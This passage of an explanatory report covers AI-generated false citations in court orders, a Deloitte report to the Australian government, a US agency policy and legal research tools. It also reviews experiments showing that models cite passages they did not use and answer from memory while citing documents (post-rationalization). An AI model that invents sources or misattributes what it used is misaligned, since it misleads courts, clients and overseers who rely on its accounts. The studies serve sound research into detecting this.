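Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before he sees it. Staff must also print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach the copies to the final draft. Printing the cases would have exposed *Cousins*, which does not exist, but not most of the other errors, which concerned the court's own file. To catch those, the second clerk would have to compare the draft with the complaint, the declarations and the text of the law. Wingate does not specify this in his letter.

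Neals put his spoken ban on generative AI in research and drafting into writing and strengthened his review process. As at West Midlands Police, the chatbot use was already unauthorised, and in both courts the draft reached the docket without the review meant to catch its errors. A written ban is harder to misunderstand, but a technical block on docketing an order until the judge has approved the final version would address the missed review more directly.

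The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it had sent interim guidance on AI use to all federal courts on 31 July 2025, the day before Wingate declined to explain his order. The guidance cautions judges against delegating decisions to AI and recommends that users independently verify everything it generates. It also states that they remain accountable for the work and suggests that they consider whether to disclose their use of AI. It is less strict than Neals's ban because it aims to allow experiments. The office's summary mentions neither keeping prompts nor how courts should correct a published order.

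A proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, open for public comment until February 2026, covered machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness, so it would not have applied to a judge's own order. In New York, Judge Cronan began requiring lawyers to disclose any use of AI and certify that they had personally checked their filings. Grassley urged judges to hold themselves to the same standard. In October 2026, Robinson was still telling readers to watch whether courts would adopt more formal rules for judges' chambers.

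## A consultancy report to the Australian government with invented references

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by the consultancy Deloitte that cited books and articles that do not exist. Deloitte later corrected the references and said its findings still stood. The government has since released emails and letters about the report under freedom of information (FOI) law. They describe how staff used AI in more detail than the two US judges' letters or the published evidence about West Midlands Police.

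### What the department bought

Australia uses the Targeted Compliance Framework to penalise welfare recipients who fail to meet conditions such as looking for work. Software applies many of the penalties, including pauses in payments. In December 2024 the department hired Deloitte to review the system independently and compare its computer code with the law and official policy. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) puts the price at A$440,000.

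Deloitte delivered a statement of assurance in June 2025 and a final report dated 4 July. Deloitte found poor documentation and undetected defects, and concluded that a punitive approach had worsened the effects of system errors on recipients. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also found that hundreds of payment suspensions had been unlawful.

### How the errors came to light

On 1 July, before publication, an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 "formatting issues" in the footnotes, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents Released Under FOI*. Nine concerned broken links, and the rest were about page numbers. The citations to the invented books had no links, so testing links could not have exposed them.

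Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, recognised the problem because he knew the field. Deloitte had cited a 2021 book about Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency, by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. "I would've studied that book if it existed", Rudge told the Australian Financial Review, which broke the story, in *How One Academic Unraveled Deloitte's AI Errors* (2025). On 22 August a reporter told the department that Crawford had confirmed that this book and another in the footnotes did not exist. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams also appeared to be invented, and one by Terry Carney had the wrong title.

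Five days later the reporter told the department about further errors in Deloitte's account of *Amato v Commonwealth*. This was a leading case on "robo-debt", an earlier automated scheme that had demanded unlawful repayments from welfare recipients. Deloitte attributed two sentences on the burden of proof to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a decision by "Justice Davis". The judge's name is Davies, and her orders contain neither the quotation nor paragraphs with those numbers. The case number Deloitte gave belongs to an unrelated migration case.

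Officials checked the footnotes one by one. More than a dozen of the cited works could not be found, although some were government factsheets or policy briefs that may have gone offline. One footnote cited a 2014 speech by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry". The official checking it found a Justice Perry and a Dr Natalie Cujes, and noted that the forum where the speech was supposedly given had not met that month.

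This check also had limits. Deloitte repeatedly gave the wrong number for one Ombudsman report, and officials caught the mistake in three footnotes but marked two others with the same mistake "Accurate". Their notes mostly concern titles, authors, dates and links. Checking whether a source supports the sentence that cites it is a separate task and takes much longer.

### Two separate uses of AI

Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance released as *FOI 25-26/084*. The firm had used tools based on a language model to analyse the code, with the consent of the employment department. The department held the licence and ran the tools in its own account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

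At the end of the project, staff also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI platform, to shorten a summary of the *Amato* case and to "complete and format" citations. They gave the AI the prepared summary, a full list of sources and the draft citations. By this account, the AI rewrote text that staff had supplied and did not search the department's records or the web. Asking a model to complete a citation is risky because, if a page number or title is missing from both the draft and the source list, the model has nothing to copy and may generate a plausible one.

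That could explain the wrong title on Carney's article, but it is a less convincing explanation for the others. The report cited the nonexistent Crawford book six times, each with a different page range. Deloitte proposed replacing all six citations with the same chapter by three authors, and gave no page numbers. It proposed replacing Adams's supposed 2012 article on social security with her 2014 article about the office of the information commissioner, along with an extra reference by other authors. Either these works were on the original list and the AI changed far more than their formatting, or somebody found them later to replace sources that had never existed. The original source list and the prompts would show which happened.

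Someone may also have used AI to find sources. Two web addresses in the footnotes end with a website's name repeated and joined by "+2" or "+10". These endings resemble the source labels that can remain when a user copies a ChatGPT answer based on a web search. Deloitte's letter does not mention such searches.

Deloitte told the finance department that it had informed the employment department of the "nature and cause" of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, disputed this in a letter dated 8 September, which appears in a second release, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI*. She wrote that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed citations but had never told her department that generative AI was the cause. The firm had also acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

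### The revised report

The department put a new version on its website on Friday 3 October, before a long weekend in much of Australia. Tadros and Karp compared it with the original. The count of sources in the table comes from *Deloitte will refund Australian government for AI hallucination-filled report*.

| Part of the report | July version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Works attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford | A dozen references to two nonexistent works | Deleted |
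| Work attributed to Björn Regnell, a Swedish professor | Two references to a nonexistent work | Deleted |
| The *Amato* case | Invented quotation from "Justice Davis" | Quotation deleted and summary revised |
| Reference list | 141 sources | 127 of those sources remain |
| Use of generative AI | Not disclosed | The methodology discloses tools based on GPT-4o |
| Recommendations | Original recommendations | No changes, according to the department |

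Deloitte wrote in the new methodology that it had used the GPT-4o tools for "traceability and documentation gaps", and that they ran on the department's own Azure account. In software, traceability means being able to follow each requirement, here a legal rule, to the code that implements it. Since the system was poorly documented, the model presumably helped the reviewers work out what undocumented code did and which rule it implemented. An error by the model could have affected a finding about the system, so readers need to know that it was used, which findings relied on it, and how engineers checked its output.

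But the disclosure covers the use the department had approved, whereas Deloitte had told the finance department that the errors came from the tools it used for the citations and the case summary. When the firm listed the changes in its letter of 26 September, it mentioned no disclosure about MyAssist or ChatGPT. A reader of the new methodology could easily conclude that the tools on the government's account had invented the books. Rudge called the disclosure a "confession" and took it as proof that AI had caused the errors. He was right about the cause, but the better evidence was in a letter the public had not yet seen.

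Rishniw had asked for a statement of the corrections that the department could publish with the new version. Deloitte marked its letter confidential. It also sent copies of both documents showing the revisions, under the subject line "Not for distribution". Unlike the US courts, the department had a document showing exactly what had changed, but Deloitte did not intend the public to see it.

### Whether the references mattered

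On 22 August Deloitte told the department that the errors in the footnotes and reference list did not affect the report's substance. It also wrote in a draft media statement that "the content of each article referenced is accurate", although the report cited articles that did not exist. Rudge argued that nobody could trust the recommendations.

If Deloitte could remove a reference without weakening any claim, the reference supported none of them, though it may have made the report look better researched than it was.

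In the firm's defence, its main evidence came from code, interviews and the department's documents rather than the academic literature, and many footnotes cite numbered interview records and files. A software defect is still a defect even if a footnote about regulatory theory is false. This defence holds for the findings about how the system worked, and withdrawing all of them because of the invented books would have been an overreaction.

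It works less well for the recommendations. Deloitte cited Carney in support of an overall strategy for developing the system, although the reporter pointed out that Carney had argued in his article against excessively restrictive conditions on welfare. The firm replied that the conflict was "largely academic" and that a modular system would leave room for human assessment. That may be true, but it is Deloitte's argument, and citing Carney made it look like an independent expert's conclusion. The *Amato* quotation likewise presented a statement about the burden of proof as a federal judge's. The principle may be sound, but a welfare recipient who wanted to rely on it in an appeal would need a real judgment.

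References also let outsiders test a report. The interview records are not public, so an outsider like Rudge could check the published literature but not the evidence on which Deloitte says its findings rest. Once he found invented books among the references, he had good reason to doubt the care taken with the evidence he could not check. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a further review, but the firm could have reassured readers more by publishing a list that linked each finding to the code, test or interview behind it.

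### The refund and the contract terms

At Rishniw's request, Deloitte refunded the last instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the price. The Australian Greens reported in a statement on a Senate hearing, *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), that the finance department had learned of the errors from the media.

On 14 October the firm's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised and wrote that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes" (Deloitte, 2025). Six weeks earlier the firm had told the finance department that staff had reviewed the AI output as their training required but had missed some errors. By December the department was reviewing whether Deloitte should remain an approved government supplier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

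Catenaa's *Deloitte admits using AI in $440,000 government report* (2025) reported that the employment department had indicated future consultancy contracts could include stricter rules on AI-generated content. Deloitte had asked permission to use AI on the code, so a clause that only required suppliers to declare whether they used AI might not have revealed its use on the citations. A more useful clause would require the supplier to list each task for which it used a model, and to hand over the source list and prompts if the client later found an error.

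### Two cases from 2026

KPMG, another large consultancy, faced similar accusations in June 2026 over a report about AI. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (Hale, 2026) covered the case alongside GPTZero's warning about invented citations. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-written text, so it has a commercial interest in such discoveries, but anyone can check whether a cited work exists without relying on that software. Showing that AI invented the citation takes further evidence, such as a prompt or an admission like Deloitte's.

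A US court had no such admission when it considered a policy of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Under new conditions that HHS announced in June 2026, recipients of grants to prevent teenage pregnancy would have to teach "body literacy", which the department defined as the ability to understand how a healthy body functions. Congress reserves three quarters of the grant money for repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has shown to work. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper pointed out that HHS acknowledged a "near absence" of education standards for body literacy.

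According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs looked up the seven studies HHS had cited on the subject. Two appeared to be invented. Three were attributed to real authors but to journals that had never published them, and the similar articles she found elsewhere did not support the department's claims. One of the three was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, but HHS had cited it in discussing adolescents' decisions. She did not challenge the other two studies.

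Cooper wrote that the studies "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions" for which HHS cited them, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He inferred the use of AI from the pattern of errors and did not identify a tool or who used it. A careless human author could also attach the wrong journal to a real article, though two entirely invented studies are harder to explain by carelessness.

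The references mattered more here than in Deloitte's report because US law requires an agency to give reasonable explanations for its policies. Without those studies, HHS had even less evidence for a condition that it wanted to impose on every recipient. Cooper also found that several of the new conditions were probably too vague to follow, and that the record contradicted the department's preference for teaching only abstinence.

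Cooper (2026), in *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, barred HHS from applying the policy until he reaches a final decision, but declined to restore the grants HHS had already cancelled. In mid-September the two sides were still arguing over a request to hold funds, according to Georgetown Law's (2026) list of filings.

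## Legal research tools and invented cases in court

Like the studies HHS cited, a case that a lawyer cites to a court may not exist or may not support the claim. It may also have supported the claim until a higher court or a later decision overruled it.

Software that retrieves passages from real judgments and links each citation to its source will seldom cite a judgment that does not exist. But a working link does not show that the judgment supports the sentence citing it, or that courts still follow it. A search of a legal database exposes a false case number, but someone has to check how later courts treated a real case to find out whether it is still good law.

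*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls invented cases "the simplest failure, not the whole problem". It argues for checking each important legal claim in an answer against the authority for it, given the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the proceedings. The check would also cover authority that the answer left out, like the 27 complaints missing from the answer in the invented city example.

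### How the Stanford test worked

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. Both launched chatbots based on retrieval-augmented generation in late 2023 and early 2024. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* with 202 questions, which they registered in advance so that nobody could accuse them of choosing questions the tools got wrong.

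Eighty of the questions covered general legal research, including some from practice bar exams. Another 70 asked about points where courts disagree or the law has changed. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise, such as the idea that a pedestrian could face a theft charge for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach solar panels.

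The researchers pasted each question into a new conversation in each of three commercial tools. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search cases and statutes, while Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides written by the company's lawyers. For comparison, they put the same questions to GPT-4, which had no database to search.

They then graded the answers by hand, marking an answer incorrect if it contained any false information. They checked the sources of each correct answer and called it *grounded* if valid sources supported its main claims, *misgrounded* if a cited source did not support the claim or did not apply, and *ungrounded* if the main claims had no citation. They counted incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations, so the definition covered all three faults in legal citations. They counted refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete.

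These rules were strict about errors but lenient about omissions, so a partial answer could count as correct. To test whether other people would apply the rules the same way, a fourth person regraded 48 of the answers without seeing the first grades. The two sets of grades agreed 85.4% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.77.

| Tool (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
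|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | About 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | About 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. However, Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI also gave fewer direct answers, and those answers were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4's. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Longer answers contain more claims that could be false and take longer to check.

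### Real citations to the wrong law

The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. Its answer was a real case that a different judge had decided. Westlaw's tool attributed a rule about collateral for fraudulent loans to the Supreme Court, citing a case in which the court had held the opposite. In another answer, Lexis+ AI presented a California decision on car searches as good law and cited the case that had overturned it.

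Some answers also contained invented material, even with retrieval. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. The researchers traced the error to a 1996 court decision that the system had retrieved.

All three products listed the documents they had retrieved, though not the exact passages given to the model. By comparing the documents with the answers, the researchers identified likely causes of the hallucinations, and some answers had more than one. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw's tool. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often because the model had misread a relevant document. In some cases the researchers could not tell whether the passage given to the model lacked the key information or the model had failed to use it, which a log of the passages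 would have shown.

They also noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspected that the system added citations after writing the text and withheld any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, a feature meant to keep bad citations out of answers also removed the link that would have shown readers the rule was outdated. Grading of this kind cannot show whether a cited passage influenced the answer, a property known as citation faithfulness.

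### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers' three requests for access to it. In Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), the company objected that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for research into cases and statutes, which was not its purpose. This was a reasonable complaint about that tool's many incomplete answers. Thomson Reuters granted access to AI-Assisted Research, the tool it had recommended, after the study came out. AI-Assisted Research gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

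Thomson Reuters then said that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Easier questions and a different treatment of incomplete answers may explain part of the gap between 90% and the 42% in the Stanford test. But Westlaw's tool would have scored only 67% in that test even if every incomplete answer had counted as a success.

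LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination, and that a new version released in late April had addressed many of the problems. The researchers had finished testing Lexis+ AI by then and did not claim that their results applied to the new version. LexisNexis also said that "hallucination-free" described linked citations, which users could open and review. Magesh and colleagues replied that, by that definition, a tool could link every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case, and still count as hallucination-free.

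The researchers acknowledged that their questions were deliberately hard and did not represent everyday use. They wanted to find out whether retrieval had eliminated hallucinations, as the companies' marketing suggested. An error in one of every six answers shows that it had not, but that rate can't be used to predict how often lawyers would encounter errors when asking routine questions. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told Steven Lerner of Law360 Pulse that companies that claim a system does not hallucinate have a responsibility to provide evidence.

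### Evidence since 2024

Magesh and colleagues published the work in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025, with the same error rates. These rates describe products from the spring of 2024, at least one of which appears to have run on GPT-4, and should not be quoted as the error rates of today's tools. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (August 2026) and *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) still cite the Stanford results when discussing legal research systems that use retrieval.

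*Commit or Abstain?* describes a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which newer models did not consistently hallucinate fewer citations. GPT-5.1 hallucinated citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1 with much stronger models, so the comparison does not show how current models perform, but it is a reason to test each new one.

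Lawyers have continued to report that AI research tools cite real cases that do not support the claim. A US public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had found that the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis "often cite to cases that do not stand for the principles" in their answers. In the defender's example, a tool asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity might cite a case that does not contain what the tool attributes to it. One user's experience cannot establish an error rate, but it matches the pattern in the Stanford test. *Commit or Abstain?* adds that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

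### A prosecutor's nonexistent case

In October 2025 the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, decided to charge a boy with an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. His solicitors asked for a review. On 21 April 2026 a senior Crown prosecutor decided to continue the case and wrote the official record of her decision. A Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The boy, now 14, challenged it in the High Court in *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions* [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin).

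Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) reports that the CPS disclosed the written record to the boy's lawyers on 7 October, 13 days before the hearing. The lawyers found that it referred three times to *R v J*, a supposed 2024 Court of Appeal decision that does not exist. The false citation had by then been in the official record for more than five months, and the senior colleague who confirmed the decision to prosecute had evidently not caught it.

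In a witness statement of 15 October, the prosecutor called the citation an error and said she had meant *R v JTB*, a 2009 House of Lords decision. The boy's lawyers answered that this decision did not contain the legal propositions she had attributed to the case she first cited. If they were right, she had replaced an invented case with a real one that did not support her claims. Deloitte ran a similar risk when it replaced the invented publications in its report with real ones.

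The judges acknowledged the boy's barrister's criticisms of the statement and called it "unsatisfactory", but did not discuss its faults at length. The explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because a slip of memory might shorten *JTB* to *J* but would not easily change the year, court and case number as well.

*CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judges gave a "firm answer" that the error did not affect the outcome. The boy's barrister accepted that the question was whether the principles in the record were wrong in law or contrary to CPS guidance, whatever case the prosecutor had cited for them. She also accepted that several were uncontroversial. The judges rejected her criticisms of the others and dismissed the challenge. This is a sound way to decide whether a prosecution may continue, but it meant the court did not need to find out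 where *R v J* had come from.

The judgment does not mention AI. Bot Mutiny reports that the Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. The CPS confirmed only that the error arose from legal research on the internet. If the Guardian is right, the model was answering a web search, not reading the CPS's own files, and the prosecutor may not have meant to use AI. The CPS told the newspaper that it has a strict AI policy requiring humans to check for accuracy, but staff may not think of such a policy when they use an ordinary search engine. The CPS later circulated the lesson that lawyers must cite case law from trusted legal sources, which is more useful because it applies however a lawyer found the case.

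In 2025 the CPS cited two nonexistent authorities in its response to an extradition appeal, and a junior barrister copied them into a later document, according to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*. In February 2026 the barristers dropped the citations from their written argument without explaining that they had found them to be false. The CPS later reviewed 78 other cases handled by the lawyer responsible and, Legal Futures reports, found no similar problems. The review selected cases by lawyer rather than by the tool used, so it would not have found the same false citation in a colleague's work.

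### State v. Smith and the duty to verify

On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which the defence lawyer's brief cited two fictitious cases. She admitted that the cases did not exist and that she had not checked them properly. She could not explain how they got into the brief, but said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of it. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the court removed the citations and related arguments and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel. The court did not determine where the citations came from.

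The denial could be true even if the citation came from AI. A lawyer who writes every sentence herself may take a citation from an AI summary in a search engine, as the English prosecutor apparently did, or copy one from someone else's document. A record of her searches and drafts might show which happened. The record would have to cover more than the office chatbot, because she could have used a search engine or a personal account instead.

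The court could discipline the lawyer without this information, because lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI. An English judge took the same approach in *Ayinde*, a 2025 dispute with a London council in which the claimant's lawyers cited five fictitious cases and called them "minor citation errors". New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports that Mr Justice Ritchie could not find that AI was to blame. He still referred the legal team to their regulators and ordered them to pay wasted costs, a penalty for causing the other side needless expense.

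The High Court returned to the case in June 2025 and extended responsibility beyond the individual lawyer. Heads of chambers and partners in law firms must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone who uses AI understands their duties, according to New Law Journal (2025). The court declined to start contempt proceedings against the lawyers before it, but warned that in future cases it would ask whether those leaders had met this responsibility.

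*Commit or Abstain?* reports that the State Bar of California has proposed a rule that would require lawyers to verify that every authority they cite exists and is accurate. The accuracy requirement matters because a lawyer can cite a real case and still misstate what the court decided. Magesh and colleagues point out that a lawyer who checks every claim and citation by hand loses much of the time the tool was supposed to save. Skipping these checks may breach a lawyer's professional duties of competence and supervision.

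This duty protects the court from bad citations even when nobody knows where they came from. It does less to prevent new ones, because a law firm that doesn't know whether its false citation came from a chatbot, a search engine or an old brief can't tell which source to warn its staff about.

### Counting cases without a denominator

Several organisations and individuals count court cases involving invented material or other misuse of AI. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them (57%) from 2026. British totals are much smaller. The barrister Matthew Lee marked the hundredth entry in his list on 28 October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026), and the Guardian counted 101 a few days later. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative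 Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026.

These totals measure different things. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases as well as confirmed ones. The Bureau searched only published judgments, but it counted undisclosed AI use and other problems as well as false citations. In one of its cases, a police officer gave Microsoft Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a victim's statement "to achieve the highest sentence". The appeal judges said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. They could be specific because they knew how the officer had produced the statement, whereas the Nebraska court did not know how the false citations in *Smith* had been produced.

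None of the totals gives an error rate, because nobody records how many court documents lawyers and litigants prepare with AI, including those without mistakes. A rise in the count could mean that more people use AI, that opponents check citations more often, or that more judges mention the problem in their rulings. The lists also miss errors nobody noticed and rulings courts did not publish. Lee thinks the known cases may be the "tip of the iceberg" because many lower court decisions never appear.

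The lists probably miss more of the subtle errors than the obvious ones. When an opponent cannot find a cited case, the judge can confirm the problem at once, but when a real case doesn't quite support the argument, the two sides may treat it as an ordinary disagreement about the law. The people involved also differ from the users of commercial research tools. The Guardian, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), reported that most of the year's AI-related errors in court came from people without legal qualifications who were representing themselves.

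The company Axis Intelligence runs a tracker that excludes judgments identifying false citations without establishing their origin, yet it listed *State v. Smith* among 48 documented AI incidents. Newsroom America found that the entry correctly reported the lawyer's denial but still named generative AI as the system involved. The tracker screens judgments with a text-matching rule and a model that must quote the judgment exactly, and editors can also add entries themselves. It is unclear whether the screening or an editor added this one. An exact quotation would not have prevented the mistake, because a judgment can contain the quoted words without supporting the label.

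## Experiments on whether a cited passage was used

Researchers test whether a cited passage influenced an answer by changing the documents a model receives and seeing whether the answer or its citations change too. Grading answers, as Magesh and colleagues did with the legal research tools, cannot show this influence. The experiments that change documents have mostly used factual questions and passages from Wikipedia or other websites, so their error rates may not carry over to a council's complaints or a police force's files.

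### Correct and faithful citations

These experiments build on the distinction between correct and faithful citations in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024). A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement. A correct citation is also faithful if the system retrieved the passage for this question and the passage causally affected the statement.

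Suppose a model receives two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany and the other mentioning only Berlin's nightlife. Someone asks for the capital, and the model answers "Berlin". Citing the second document would be incorrect. Citing the first is correct, and it is also faithful if the model took the answer from there. But the model almost certainly learned the capital during training, so it may have answered from memory and then cited the document that matched its answer, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The reader sees the same answer and citation either way.

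### The planting test

Adding irrelevant text to the documents should not move a faithful citation. To check this, the planting test starts with an ordinary answer that has citations. The researchers copy a few words of the answer into a passage that the model did not cite for those words. They then ask the same question again and check whether the citation has moved to the altered passage.

Wallat and colleagues tried this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. The copied words were usually a short phrase such as "Emperor penguin". When the researchers added the phrase to a randomly chosen document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for documents that the model had classified as relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. The 2024 headline result, that the model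 post-rationalized up to 57% of its citations, comes from one model under conditions meant to mislead it, so it does not estimate how often ordinary citations are unfaithful.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on smaller models and added a control. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When they added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still available.

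The control accounts for the possibility that editing the documents changes which passage the model cites for some reason other than the copied words. Khan and Bhuyan measured how often the model cited the altered passage, then how often it cited the same passage without the copied words, and subtracted the second rate from the first. In their main version, they added the words to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, so the second rate is zero by design. Removing the words restores the original prompt, and because the model always chose the most probable next token, it would repeat its original answer, which did not cite that passage.

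The experiment tested four models. The baseline is the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the other three are search agents that other teams had trained from it. The table shows how often the citation moved to the altered passage.

| Question set | Baseline | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
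| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

On NQ and HAGRID, about one in seven of the baseline's citations moved. The rate on RAGTruth was much lower, perhaps because its passages come from ordinary web pages or because its answers are longer. Because the rate varies so much between collections, an institution would have to run the test on its own documents to learn about its own system.

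Another version of the test shows why the control matters. Khan and Bhuyan added the words to a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence, and counted any citation of that passage in the new answer. The raw rates for the baseline ran from 79% to 90%. With no words added, the rate was 100%, because they had selected passages that the model cited, so the planted words could not have caused the high rates. Without the control, the raw rates would suggest widespread post-rationalization.

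When they counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the rates fell to between 11% and 20%, and only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues' 55% comes from the same kind of passage. They looked for citations attached to the copied statement, which should avoid this mistake, but reported no control.

The result also has a more charitable reading, because the prompt told the models to use only the numbered passages and to end every sentence with exactly one citation. A model that cites a passage containing the copied words may be following these instructions, if clumsily. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and did not check a sample of cases by hand. This explanation is weak in the Joker example, because "Heath Ledger plays the" does not say what he plays. Even so, the model may have taken the answer from the article about Ledger and then attached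 the wrong number. The test shows that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but not that the answer came from memory.

### Rewarding correct answers

The developers of the three search agents had trained them with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer and the model receives credit if it is right. Khan and Bhuyan found no improvement in how faithfully the agents cited documents, even though they had been trained to find correct answers in them. The only statistically significant difference from the baseline was for the worse, a rise of 3 percentage points for R-Search on RAGTruth.

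The likely reason is that no part of the reward depended on whether the model cited the passage it had used. The program compares the answer with a reference answer, and R-Search also earned credit for steps in its search. The experiment could detect a change of about seven points but might have missed a smaller improvement. It also gave every model the same five passages and did not let the agents search as they had been trained to. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the NQ questions, compared with 30% for the baseline, possibly because it would normally have searched again.

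Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the planting test to the training reward, so that a model loses credit when its citation follows the copied words. This might help, but a model could also learn to ignore copied fragments without learning to cite what it used. Developers would need a different test to tell these outcomes apart.

### Changing a fact in the documents

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test more directly whether an answer came from memory. They take a number, often a date, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replace it with a false one in every passage, and ask the question again. If the model still gives the original number, that number cannot have come from the altered passages.

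In one case, the altered passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but the model correctly answered that the empire began in 1037 and cited two passages in support. In another case, the model followed the altered passages and dated the first iPhone to 1967, so its citation was faithful even though its answer was wrong.

The researchers tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory. In the four larger models, at least 89% of these answers carried a citation, so readers could rarely have spotted them by a missing citation. The share of answers from memory generally rose with size within the Qwen family, though nobody has shown that the trend continues in much larger models.

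These rates depend on how far the researchers moved the date. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model ignored 4.6% of changes of two to five years, 8.2% of changes of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% of changes of more than a century. The test therefore partly measures whether a model rejects implausible information, which is often the right response. In a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model's answer included the false date from the passages, the date from its training, and a warning that the source looked wrong. This is probably the most useful answer for someone reading an old file, because it separates what is in the file from what may be true.

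An early version of this test also exaggerated the problem. The researchers had changed the dates in the passages but not in their titles, so a model could still read the original date there. Once they fixed this, the rate for the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

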